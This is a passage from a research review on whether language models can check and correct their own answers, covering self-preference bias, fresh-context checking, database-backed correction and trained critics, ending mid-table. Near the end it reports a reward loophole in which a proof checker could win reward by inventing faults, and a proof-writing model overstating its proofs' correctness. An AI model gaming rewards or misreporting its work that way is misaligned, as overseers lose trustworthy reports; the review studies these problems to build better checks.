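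Hiding everything except the document also makes an unsupported assumption harder to detect. A reviewer who reads only "Lani has 5 jars. 55 ÷ 5 = 11" can't tell whether the question gave the number of jars. The reviewer needs the question, but Song's best-scoring condition left out the original request. Adding it lowered F1 from 28.6% to 23.8%, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

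The case for a new session is stronger when someone has argued for the wrong answer. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist repeatedly on a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and then drop the subject. Asking the model to verify its answer with that history in place restored its normal behaviour, meaning how it answers without the pressure, in at most 3 of 14 pairings of model and test. Deleting the history restored it in all 14. An instruction often fails to remove this influence, as with the contextual drag that Cheng and colleagues measured. But deletion was almost bound to succeed because it removes the pressure, and the model's normal answer may itself be wrong.

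### A fresh checker that repeats the error

In the medical-image study *Verification Mirage*, six small open models answered questions about images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers, always in a fresh context that contained only the image, the question and the proposed answer. Even then, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average.

The models varied widely in how much more readily they accepted their own errors than other models' errors. The adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of acceptance in the two cases, ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. For a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors (odds of 1.5 to 1), a ratio of 2.32 means accepting about 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means accepting about 93%.

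The proposed answer was still visible during these checks, so it could have swayed the checker. To test this, the researchers had the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was known to be wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right when scored against the reference.

Even on questions with only two possible answers, where a coin toss would correct half of the errors, the second attempt corrected 13.9%. Hiding the draft helped factored Chain-of-Verification because the model could recall many of the facts when asked short questions. In this experiment, the model had to answer the same question about the same image, and it mostly made the same mistakes.

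The checkers' verdicts also depended surprisingly little on the image. When the researchers swapped it for a similar one from the same dataset, the checkers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. This suggests that much of what led them to accept an answer was unrelated to whether it was right. It doesn't show that they ignored the image, because the similar image may often have shown the same condition.

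### Favouritism or ignorance

If models accept their own errors more often, one possible explanation is that they recognise and favour their own work. Current models do show some kind of preference for it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

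In a separate trial that showed the writers' names, the models' bias toward their own answers fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The models therefore don't need to know that an answer is theirs to favour it. They may rate highly the style and content they tend to produce. The result covers how the models rank answers, not whether they accept errors, and doctors have not finished judging the answers, so we can't tell from it how often the preference lets a mistake through.

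Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook poor judgement for favouritism. A typical study takes questions the judge got wrong and counts how often it prefers its own wrong answer to a better one. But those questions are hard for the judge, so it may choose badly whoever wrote the answers. To control for this, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge chose its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference would be favouritism.

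When Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent favouritism. About half of the results lost statistical significance. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had found that models were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this benefit.

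*Verification Mirage* holds up fairly well against this objection. It compares a model's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers, and its statistical model allows for some questions being harder for a particular checker. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models favoured their own answers whether they were right or wrong, but by an average of 7.1 points more when they were wrong. This difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 for Phi-4.

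The objection doesn't make the check more reliable, though. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer because it can't answer the question, it will also pass other models' errors on that question, and hiding who wrote the draft won't help.

### Why the experiments point in different directions

The three main designs differ in ways that go a long way towards explaining their results.

| | *Self-Correction Bench* | *Cross-Context Review* | *Verification Mirage* |
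|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Mostly planted; a small test with the models' own | Planted | The models' own |
| Material | Maths and simple questions | Code, tutorials and scripts | Medical images |
| Models | 14 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Six small open models |
| What changes | Whose turn contains the error | What the reviewer can read | Whose error it is, and whether the checker sees it |
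| Main result | 64.5% blind spot | New session beats only a second review in the same session | 71.0% of wrong answers accepted in a fresh context |

Researchers usually plant errors that a capable model could recognise. Such errors are useful for measuring the effects of context, but poor for measuring how often a model misses a mistake because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model's own uncorrected errors tend to be harder for it to recognise, since it has already missed them once. In ordinary use, a checker deals with these uncorrected errors, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how many real mistakes a new session would catch.

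The evidence from natural errors also has weaknesses. A small model that misreads a scan may be unable to detect the relevant detail, whereas it can read all the text of a maths problem. *Verification Mirage* found that models accepted wrong answers more often on medical images than on everyday ones, by 22 to 34 points. Stronger models should also miss fewer details.

Lu and colleagues had 21 somewhat larger models look for natural errors in text answers to nine sets of problems, from school maths to specialist science. The gains were largest when models checked answers from a different model family and smallest when they checked their own. The more similar the writer's and checker's answers were, the less the check helped. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Reasoning models gained very little from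 checking their own work, perhaps partly because they had already checked it while writing.

The experiments tested 2025 models, and none measured how often the strongest current models accept their own natural errors in a new session. So far, the evidence suggests that shared context explains many failures to correct errors that a model can recognise. For errors the model makes itself, the larger problem seems to be that the checker lacks the same knowledge as the writer, so using a different checker is likely to help more than starting a new session.

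The error about Lani's jars falls between the two kinds. The model made the mistake itself, but a checker that is given the question has the knowledge to catch it.

### Turning a disagreement into a small test

*Verification Mirage* proposes a remedy called MirageCheck, which asks the same model a narrower question. It applies only to answers the model has already accepted and has three stages, each in a fresh context.

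Suppose a system has accepted "collapsed lung" as the diagnosis from a chest X-ray. The model answers again without access to that diagnosis, and this time its answer is "normal". In the first stage, Contrast, the model receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as whether lung markings extend to the chest wall. In the second, Measure, it receives the image and this question but neither answer, and records its observation. In the third, Bind, it receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, with neither labeled as the original, and picks the one the observation supports. If it picks "normal", the system no longer accepts "collapsed lung".

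The second answer only shows what needs checking. It doesn't count as a vote against the first, because second answers are often wrong too.

Averaged over the six models and five datasets, false acceptance fell from 71.0% to 44.8%. Balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally and is 50% for a coin toss, rose from 55.2% to 59.8%. Calculated from these figures, false rejection rose from about 19% to 36%. The improvement in balanced accuracy was modest, but it didn't come only from accepting fewer answers. On one dataset, withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered balanced accuracy from 56% to 55%, while MirageCheck raised it to 64%.

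MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per question. On two of the datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

Telling the model what to look for in the image reduced false acceptance much more than hiding the proposed answers while it looked. Removing the Contrast stage, which determined what the model looked for, raised false acceptance by 19 percentage points, from 53% to 72%. Letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised it by 3 points.

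The researchers also used MirageCheck to guide five rounds of revision. Average accuracy barely changed, from 41.2% to 41.3%, whereas it fell to 38.6% with ordinary checks.

A more specific question also helps with text. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looking for faults in written chains of reasoning detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for. Both prompts led them to wrongly flag 20% of sound chains. A prompt aimed only at omissions found 90%, but flagged half of the sound chains. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues along similar lines that a model can usefully check its own work because several attempts reveal competing interpretations, and the checker can then focus on one disputed claim or look up a particular source.

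In the cookie problem, one attempt might assume 5 jars and another 11. That disagreement could prompt a small test of whether the question gives the number of jars, which a model can answer from the question alone. MirageCheck would then have to choose between 5 and 11, although the observation supports neither, so a version for missing premises would need to be able to reject both. If both attempts assumed 5 jars, there would be no disagreement to prompt the test.

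## Self-correction measured with and without outside information

A new session or a narrower question can help a model check its own work, but neither gives it facts it lacks. A developer deciding whether to add a check mostly wants to know whether it increases the number of correct answers. Researchers have measured this since 2023, and the results depend heavily on what information the model receives between its first answer and its second.

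### With and without the answer key

Several papers from 2023 reported that models became much more accurate when they revised their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to the use of an answer key. In the earlier experiments, the system checked the model's answer against the key and let the model try again only if the answer was wrong.

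Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer for problems and answering again with the review in its context. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (trivia that requires combining facts, which the model had to recall from memory). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

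| Model and test | First answer | After correction, with the key | After two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, accuracy can't fall, because the model never revises a right answer. But accuracy can rise through guessing alone. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a program that was told when an answer was wrong and picked at random among the untried options would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two rounds. That would raise the score to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached using the key.

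Without the answer key, every score in the table fell. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three-quarters of the school maths problems, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than the reverse. The prompt may have caused part of the drop, because it told the model to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. With more neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo's scores fell much less. Its smallest drop was from 91.5% to 91.0% on school maths, or one question in 200. But Llama-2 still fell from 64.0% to 36.5% on CommonSenseQA with neutral wording.

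A correction can be scored as successful even if the model misidentifies its mistake. In one such case, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the missing quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and $18. Its mistake was counting the absent guests twice, but in its review it rejected the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which was given in the question. It still went on to calculate the correct answer of 12 bags and $24.

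Huang and colleagues raised two further objections to earlier results, one of which concerns the number of responses generated. When three copies of ChatGPT read and criticised each other's answers for two rounds, accuracy on school maths rose from 76.7% to 83.0%. This took nine responses per question, but a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

The other objection is that feedback can supply instructions that the first prompt left unclear. In one of the Self-Refine experiments, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but the feedback then pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt raised the share to 81.8% without any correction, and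 correcting those drafts lowered it to 75.1%.

### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues turned objections like these into conditions for a fair test, which depend on the claim a researcher wants to make.

To show that a model can improve its answers unaided, researchers have to use the same model to write and revise them, without an answer key, and make the first prompt as good as they can. To show that correction works with outside information, they should also give the model that information for its first answer wherever possible. A system that can search the web while correcting could also have searched before writing. A code interpreter is an exception, because it has nothing to run until the model has written some code. To show that correction is the best use of the effort, researchers have to compare it with alternatives such as a majority vote among several answers.

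Judging by these conditions, Kamoi and colleagues found no major paper in their review that showed a model improving its answers to general tasks just by prompting itself. The difficulty was in finding the errors, since models revised well when they received reliable feedback. Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for answers that can be split into easily checked parts, such as the lists of politicians in Chain-of-Verification. They also expected correction to work on puzzles like the Game of 24, where basic arithmetic can check an answer.

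The condition about outside information matters for the claim that a later check comes too late. If a fact could have gone into the prompt before the draft, a gain from adding it afterwards shows that the fact was useful, but is not evidence for adding it late. Checking late does have an advantage, as Kamoi and colleagues point out, because a draft can reveal what to look up.

### A program as the checker

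In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it has to plan a series of moves to rearrange blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with unrelated words in place of the usual names.

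For all four kinds of problem, a program that the researchers call a sound verifier can decide with certainty whether a proposed answer is right. They compared this program with GPT-4 checking its own answers. When either checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, the program discarded each failed answer and GPT-4 restarted from the original prompt. The table shows how many of 100 problems of each kind GPT-4 solved.

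| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program reports only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program checks, up to 15 restarts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Program checks, up to 25 restarts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
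| Majority vote among 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, although only the drop in graph colouring was large. The main cause was that GPT-4 rejected right answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 right answers in graph colouring and 100 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld, and it rarely accepted a wrong one. The small models that checked medical images instead accepted too many wrong answers, so a checker's bias evidently depends on the model and the task. Self-checking did help in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of right answers and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

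Many of GPT-4's objections themselves rested on unsupported assumptions. In 72 of 100 correct colourings, it objected to a connection that the network didn't contain. Typically it picked two points of the same colour and claimed they were connected. A critic like this can introduce an unsupported assumption even when the draft was sound.

Asking GPT-4 to check step by step raised the accuracy of its verdicts on the Game of 24 from 87% to 99%, and the full loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3. So Kamoi and colleagues were right about this puzzle, but only when the checker wrote out the arithmetic. The same instruction didn't help with graph colouring or Blocksworld.

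With a perfect checker and up to 15 attempts per problem, GPT-4 solved 144 of the 400 problems when it was shown its failed attempts and told only that they were wrong, and 145 when it restarted without them. If seeing failed attempts usually led the model to repeat its mistakes, restarting should have solved clearly more problems. But failed attempts also show the model what not to repeat, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

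Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from making many attempts and having a program that could recognise a correct one. The results support this on every task except Blocksworld, where reporting the first error solved 87 problems, but 25 restarts solved only 72. Restarts also take less computation, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores on these puzzles are weak evidence of how current models would do. The advantage of a sound verifier should last longer. But it can only test an answer against conditions someone has stated, so it would pass the draft about Lani's jars.

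### Newer models and other tasks

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods and about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. Averaged over several models, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy on six of the seven sets, and Self-Refine raised it on all six sets where they tried it. Reflexion lowered accuracy on school maths by 19 points without outside tools and raised it by 3 points with them.

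The largest gains are the least convincing. On the GPQA science questions, Chain-of-Verification appears to double accuracy, from 18.6% to 37.4%. But random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first answers probably had some problem besides poor science. If many of them lacked a readable final choice, for example, almost any second attempt would have helped.

A better first prompt also accounts for some of the improvement. On school maths, Chain-of-Verification scored 92.2% and the basic prompt 86.5%, but asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0%. On AQUA, a harder set of maths problems, step-by-step reasoning didn't help, while Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 61.2% to 71.1%. The AQUA result is evidence that revision without outside information can help on some problems.

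Tie and colleagues also measured corrections and new errors separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets. Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would raise accuracy whenever fewer than about 84% of the drafts were right. For RARR, a method that searches for evidence, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, and the threshold would be about 91%. But the comparison had no control in which the model simply answered again, which would probably have corrected some of the wrong answers. Models that already reason at length gained little from the extra methods.

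Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 a task with no single right answer. The models had to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the ball's price. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. A valid new question needed a similarly tempting wrong answer and couldn't copy an existing question. Three language models judged the results.

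After the models reflected on their failures and tried again, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the models retried only questions that the judges had rejected, so the score couldn't fall, just as it couldn't with an answer key. Retrying without reflection did about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if the kinds of failure had varied at random.

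In one case, o4-mini reasoned incorrectly that a riddle about lily pads wasn't part of the test, and submitted it. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. The model had received the instruction not to copy and mentioned it, but never corrected the false belief in its reflection.

People or models reading an answer have a similar difficulty. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that restyling an explanation or adding wording about confidence didn't help readers spot wrong answers, but adding information from outside the explanation did.

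### Looking up the chemistry

In the chemistry study, Polat and colleagues measured the effect of a checker that can supply facts the model lacks. They gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B 528 prompts about chemicals and materials. The answers contained claims that could be checked against a database, such as a compound's molecular formula, a crystal's space group (its symmetry class), or a formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements).

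The models made no formula errors on well-known compounds, but 58% of the formulas they gave for the rarest group were wrong. Even with more reasoning, a model that never learned the formula of a new drug generally can't work it out from the drug's name.

The checker is an ordinary program that uses text patterns to find the claims in an answer and compares each with databases such as PubChem. If a claim doesn't match, the system gives the model the database value and prompts it for a correction. The program determines whether a claim is wrong, whereas in CRITIC the model does.

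With tools, the error rate among answers that stated a formula fell from 22% to 4%. Without tools, ordinary self-critique by the same models changed the error rates for formulas and space groups by at most one percentage point. It raised the error rate for formation energies from 31% to 38%, because it made 55 right answers wrong and corrected only 35 wrong ones.

Chain-of-Verification did slightly better than self-critique but closed none of the gaps. Formula errors went from 21.7% to 18.8% and space-group errors from 5.8% to 6.0%. After the researchers corrected for a minus sign that their program had misread, the error rate for formation energies was 29.5%, compared with 31.3% for the drafts. Each answer took four model calls. The separate questions that had helped Llama 65B recall birthplaces can't help a model recall a formula it never learned.

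Two of the researchers, including Erchin Serpedin, also wrote *Audit-of-Understanding*, which warns about checks made after the answer is written. Their chemistry results show that such a check can remove most errors of a certain kind if it supplies the missing fact.

The average combines very different results across models. Formula errors fell from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The strongest models had little formula error to fix, and their rates did not change significantly. GPT-5.5 started at only 1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 8%.

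The models had more room to improve on the half-lives of isotopes, some of which are very obscure. With the check, right answers rose from 88% to 99% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 93% for GPT-5.5. These gains are suggestive but not conclusive, because they aren't clearly significant after accounting for the number of tests.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Polat and colleagues express the effect of the check as a formula. Let e₀ be the share of answers that are wrong before the check. The check detects a share r_d of these errors, and the model repairs a share r_p of those detected. A wrong answer therefore becomes right with probability r_d r_p, which leaves a share e₀(1 − r_d r_p) of all answers wrong.

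The check can also do harm. A share 1 − e₀ of the answers are right to begin with. If the check wrongly flags a share f of them, and the model spoils a share b of those when it responds, the check adds (1 − e₀)fb new errors. The share of wrong answers after the check, e₁, is the sum of the two:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)fb$$

Here f is the false rejection rate, and 1 − r_d is the false acceptance rate. The formula covers only answers that state a checkable claim before and after self-correction.

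For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. If the harm term is close to zero, then

$$e_1 \approx 0.22 \times (1 - 0.82 \times 0.97) = 0.045$$

or 4.5%, close to the 4% that the researchers observed. Out of 1,000 formulas, 220 would start out wrong. The check would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair 175. Of the 45 remaining errors, about 40 would never have been flagged and only 5 would have survived a correction. The harm was small but not quite zero, since a paired comparison of 444 answers found 86 that went from wrong to right and 6 that went from right to wrong.

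The checking program detected 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the kind of claim, and the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged. Detection was worst for formation energies, where the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%. About half of the formulas from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, were wrong, and the program missed them because the model wrote its formulas with subscript numerals that the program couldn't read.

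The high repair rates are strong evidence that a checker's feedback can overcome a wrong draft's influence on a model. When Cheng and colleagues labelled a draft as wrong, several models still did worse than they did with no draft. But a label doesn't include a correction, whereas the database supplies the right value. Copying that value is also much easier than solving a maths problem again, so the repair rate is weak evidence of how well a model can rethink an argument.

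### A warning without the missing fact

Another experiment in the same study separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the fact. For formation energies, the researchers added a second detector that, like SelfCheckGPT, looks for disagreement between repeated answers. It raised detection from 19% to about 94% where the program could read the values, but it could not supply a reference value.

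Accuracy didn't improve. After a flag, the model's new answer was right only 46% of the time. The detector also flagged nearly everything, including 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, because the model's answers varied whether or not the first one was right. In the formula, r_d rose, but r_p was low and f was high.

Extra attempts can still help when the model sometimes produces the right value. Generating eight answers and keeping the best-ranked one reduced the error rate for formation energies to 21%, slightly below the 24% from database correction. Polat and colleagues think that many of these values were in the training data but the models reproduced them unreliably, so the eight answers often included the right one. For an unfamiliar formula, all eight answers were likely to be wrong.

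### Giving the model the fact first

Kamoi and colleagues ask for correction to be compared with giving the model the same outside information before it writes anything. When Polat and colleagues put the correct database record in the original prompt, 0.3% of the stated formulas were wrong, compared with 4% after correction.

They still favour correction, because 42% of the answers written with the record in the prompt didn't state a formula in a form their program could recognise. Counting those as failures gives a failure rate of 43%, compared with 25% for correction. However, about two-thirds of the unrecognised answers contained the right formula.

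A more realistic version of early lookup did much better. A program searched for each compound by name and put whatever it found in the prompt. Only 0.2% of the stated formulas were wrong and 4.8% of answers lacked a recognisable one, a failure rate of about 5%. For formulas, supplying the fact early seems clearly better than correcting the draft later, though it requires a search for every question, about three times as many as correction needs. For crystals and formation energies, the program found a record for only about a fifth of the names, and early lookup brought almost no benefit.

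### When the reference is misleading

Outside information can also mislead a checker. When models gave a material's band gap, an energy that determines how well the material conducts electricity, they usually gave measured values. The database used to check them contained values from a calculation method that tends to give results that are too low. A simple comparison, which assumed without support that both numbers described the same thing, flagged 116 answers as errors. Of these, 107 were correct measurements, and "correcting" them would have replaced good answers with worse ones.

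A similar problem arose with physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 began with every constant right, so e₀ was zero and only the harm term could change their scores. The check lowered those scores from 100% to 97.1% and 94.3%, respectively, by flagging correct values as wrong. The drops disappeared when the researchers updated the convention behind one of their reference values.

### From a corrected fact to a corrected answer

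A draft may use a wrong fact before the check corrects it. Polat and colleagues tested this with 52 tasks in which the final answer depended on a checkable claim. In half of them, the model had to calculate a compound's molar mass (the mass of a standard amount of it) from its formula.

Correcting only the formulas and other basic facts didn't help. The models got 83% of final answers right without the check and 80% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The check fixed 28% of the errors that had carried through to a final answer, because it didn't cover the arithmetic that followed. Most of the claims it flagged had no bearing on the answer, and the extra round of writing made 8% of the correct answers wrong.

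The researchers then added a step in which a program calculated the final answer from the verified fact and gave it to the model if the model's own answer was different. This raised accuracy to 90%. Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which rose from 73% to 100%, while the other three models changed little.

The same applies to the draft about Lani's cookies. If a record showed that Lani has 11 jars, replacing "5 jars" with "11 jars" would correct the premise, but the draft's answer would still be 11 cookies per jar until the model or a program divided 55 by 11.

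## Models trained to check, in tests and in use

Developers can check a chemical formula against a database, but no database lists the faults in a new proof or newly written code, so they have tried to train better checkers for such tasks. The best argument for this is that ordinary training gives a model far more practice at producing answers than at finding faults in them. A model may therefore approve a bad answer because it never learned to look for the fault, even though it knows enough to recognize it. Practice could then improve its checking without teaching it new facts.

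### Practice on planted bugs

An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and a model's answer, then comments on passages of the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to check that an existing critic model missed it at least once in three tries. They then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from their own description. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

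Planting a bug in the code gives the raters a known fault to look for in each critique. They agreed less often about which critique was better when no bug had been planted, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

In one example, a program must open only files inside the directory "/safedir", but its code accepts any path that begins with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a directory with a similar name would get through. Nothing in the question supported the code's assumption that every such path is inside "/safedir", and the critic could catch the error using knowledge of how file paths work.

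Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with a model's own errors. The human reviewers had typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT reported more trivial or nonexistent faults than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but raised more false alarms, and a setting in the final system adjusts the balance between the two. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

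### Practice on revising

CriticGPT points out errors for someone else to correct. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to revise its own answers without outside information. The model solves a problem, is told there might be an error, and answers again.

Two simpler kinds of training had failed. A model trained on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones got better at correcting those examples but worse at correcting its own new mistakes. A model rewarded for its second answer learned to give its best answer first and then not change it.

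SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that the model still has mistakes to learn to correct. The second stage rewards both answers for being right and adds α(r₂ − r₁) to the second answer's reward, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a mistake therefore adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and leaving an answer alone adds nothing.

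The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, as percentages of 500 competition maths problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |

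The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between a gain of 4.4 points with SCoRe and a loss of 11.2 without it. Most of the improvement comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model trained with SCoRe still failed to correct about six in seven of its wrong first answers. A model trained only to answer well got 61.8% right at the first attempt, so learning to revise added 2.6 points to that.

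For a fixed number of answers, though, revision did help. A majority vote among 32 independent answers per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and the gain was 10.5 points when half of the 32 were revisions of the other half.

### A checker for proofs, and a check on the checker

SCoRe and Critic-CoT rely on problems with known final answers. This doesn't work for proofs, which often have no final number to compare, and even a correct number can come from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead had mathematicians grade proofs. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and justifies every step, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

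This grading penalizes an unsupported assumption whether or not it is true. A proof containing "Lani has 5 jars" would lose marks because nothing justifies the claim.

The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and predicts the grade. Its first reward depended mainly on how close its grade s′ was to the mathematicians' grade s. This left a loophole, because the checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low grade and inventing the reasons. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. The full reward is

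$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_format is 1 if the review follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the review. With this reward, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those quality scores as well as the reward, however, so some of the rise may reflect reviews that suit the meta-verifier.

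The researchers then used the checker to train a model that writes proofs. This model had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the checker could easily find flaws in them, so they trained it to review each proof after writing it, basing 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the review. A worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the review is accurate and zero if the review claims full marks.

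As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the checker needed new examples. The researchers automated the grading by running many independent reviews of each proof and using the meta-verifier to check any faults they reported. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct. This method completely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. The automatic grades agreed well with expert judgements, but if every review misses the same unsupported assumption, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the checker learns to accept proofs like it.

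On hard problems, the finished system starts with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. For up to 16 rounds, it revises the best proofs using reviews that found faults, and it stops early if a proof passes all 64 reviews. By the mathematicians' grading, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

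### What each round of revision adds

Those totals don't separate the effect of revising from that of making many attempts. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) give results by round for a similar system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They used the general model and two versions with further training, one on example proofs and reviews and the other by reinforcement learning. The system officially entered the 2026 IMO and, without outside tools, scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold.

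The test below uses 30 problems worth 7 points each, for a maximum of 210. In the first three columns of scores, one model does all the writing, checking and revising. A problem scores zero unless the system's own checkers accept a proof, which a jury of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then grades. The number of accepted problems is in brackets.

| After round | General model | Trained on examples | Trained by reinforcement learning | All three together |
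|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 70 (10) | 47 (7) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 98 (14) | 82 (12) | 160 (23) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 126 (18) | 137 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 147 (21) | 152 (23) | 167 (25) |

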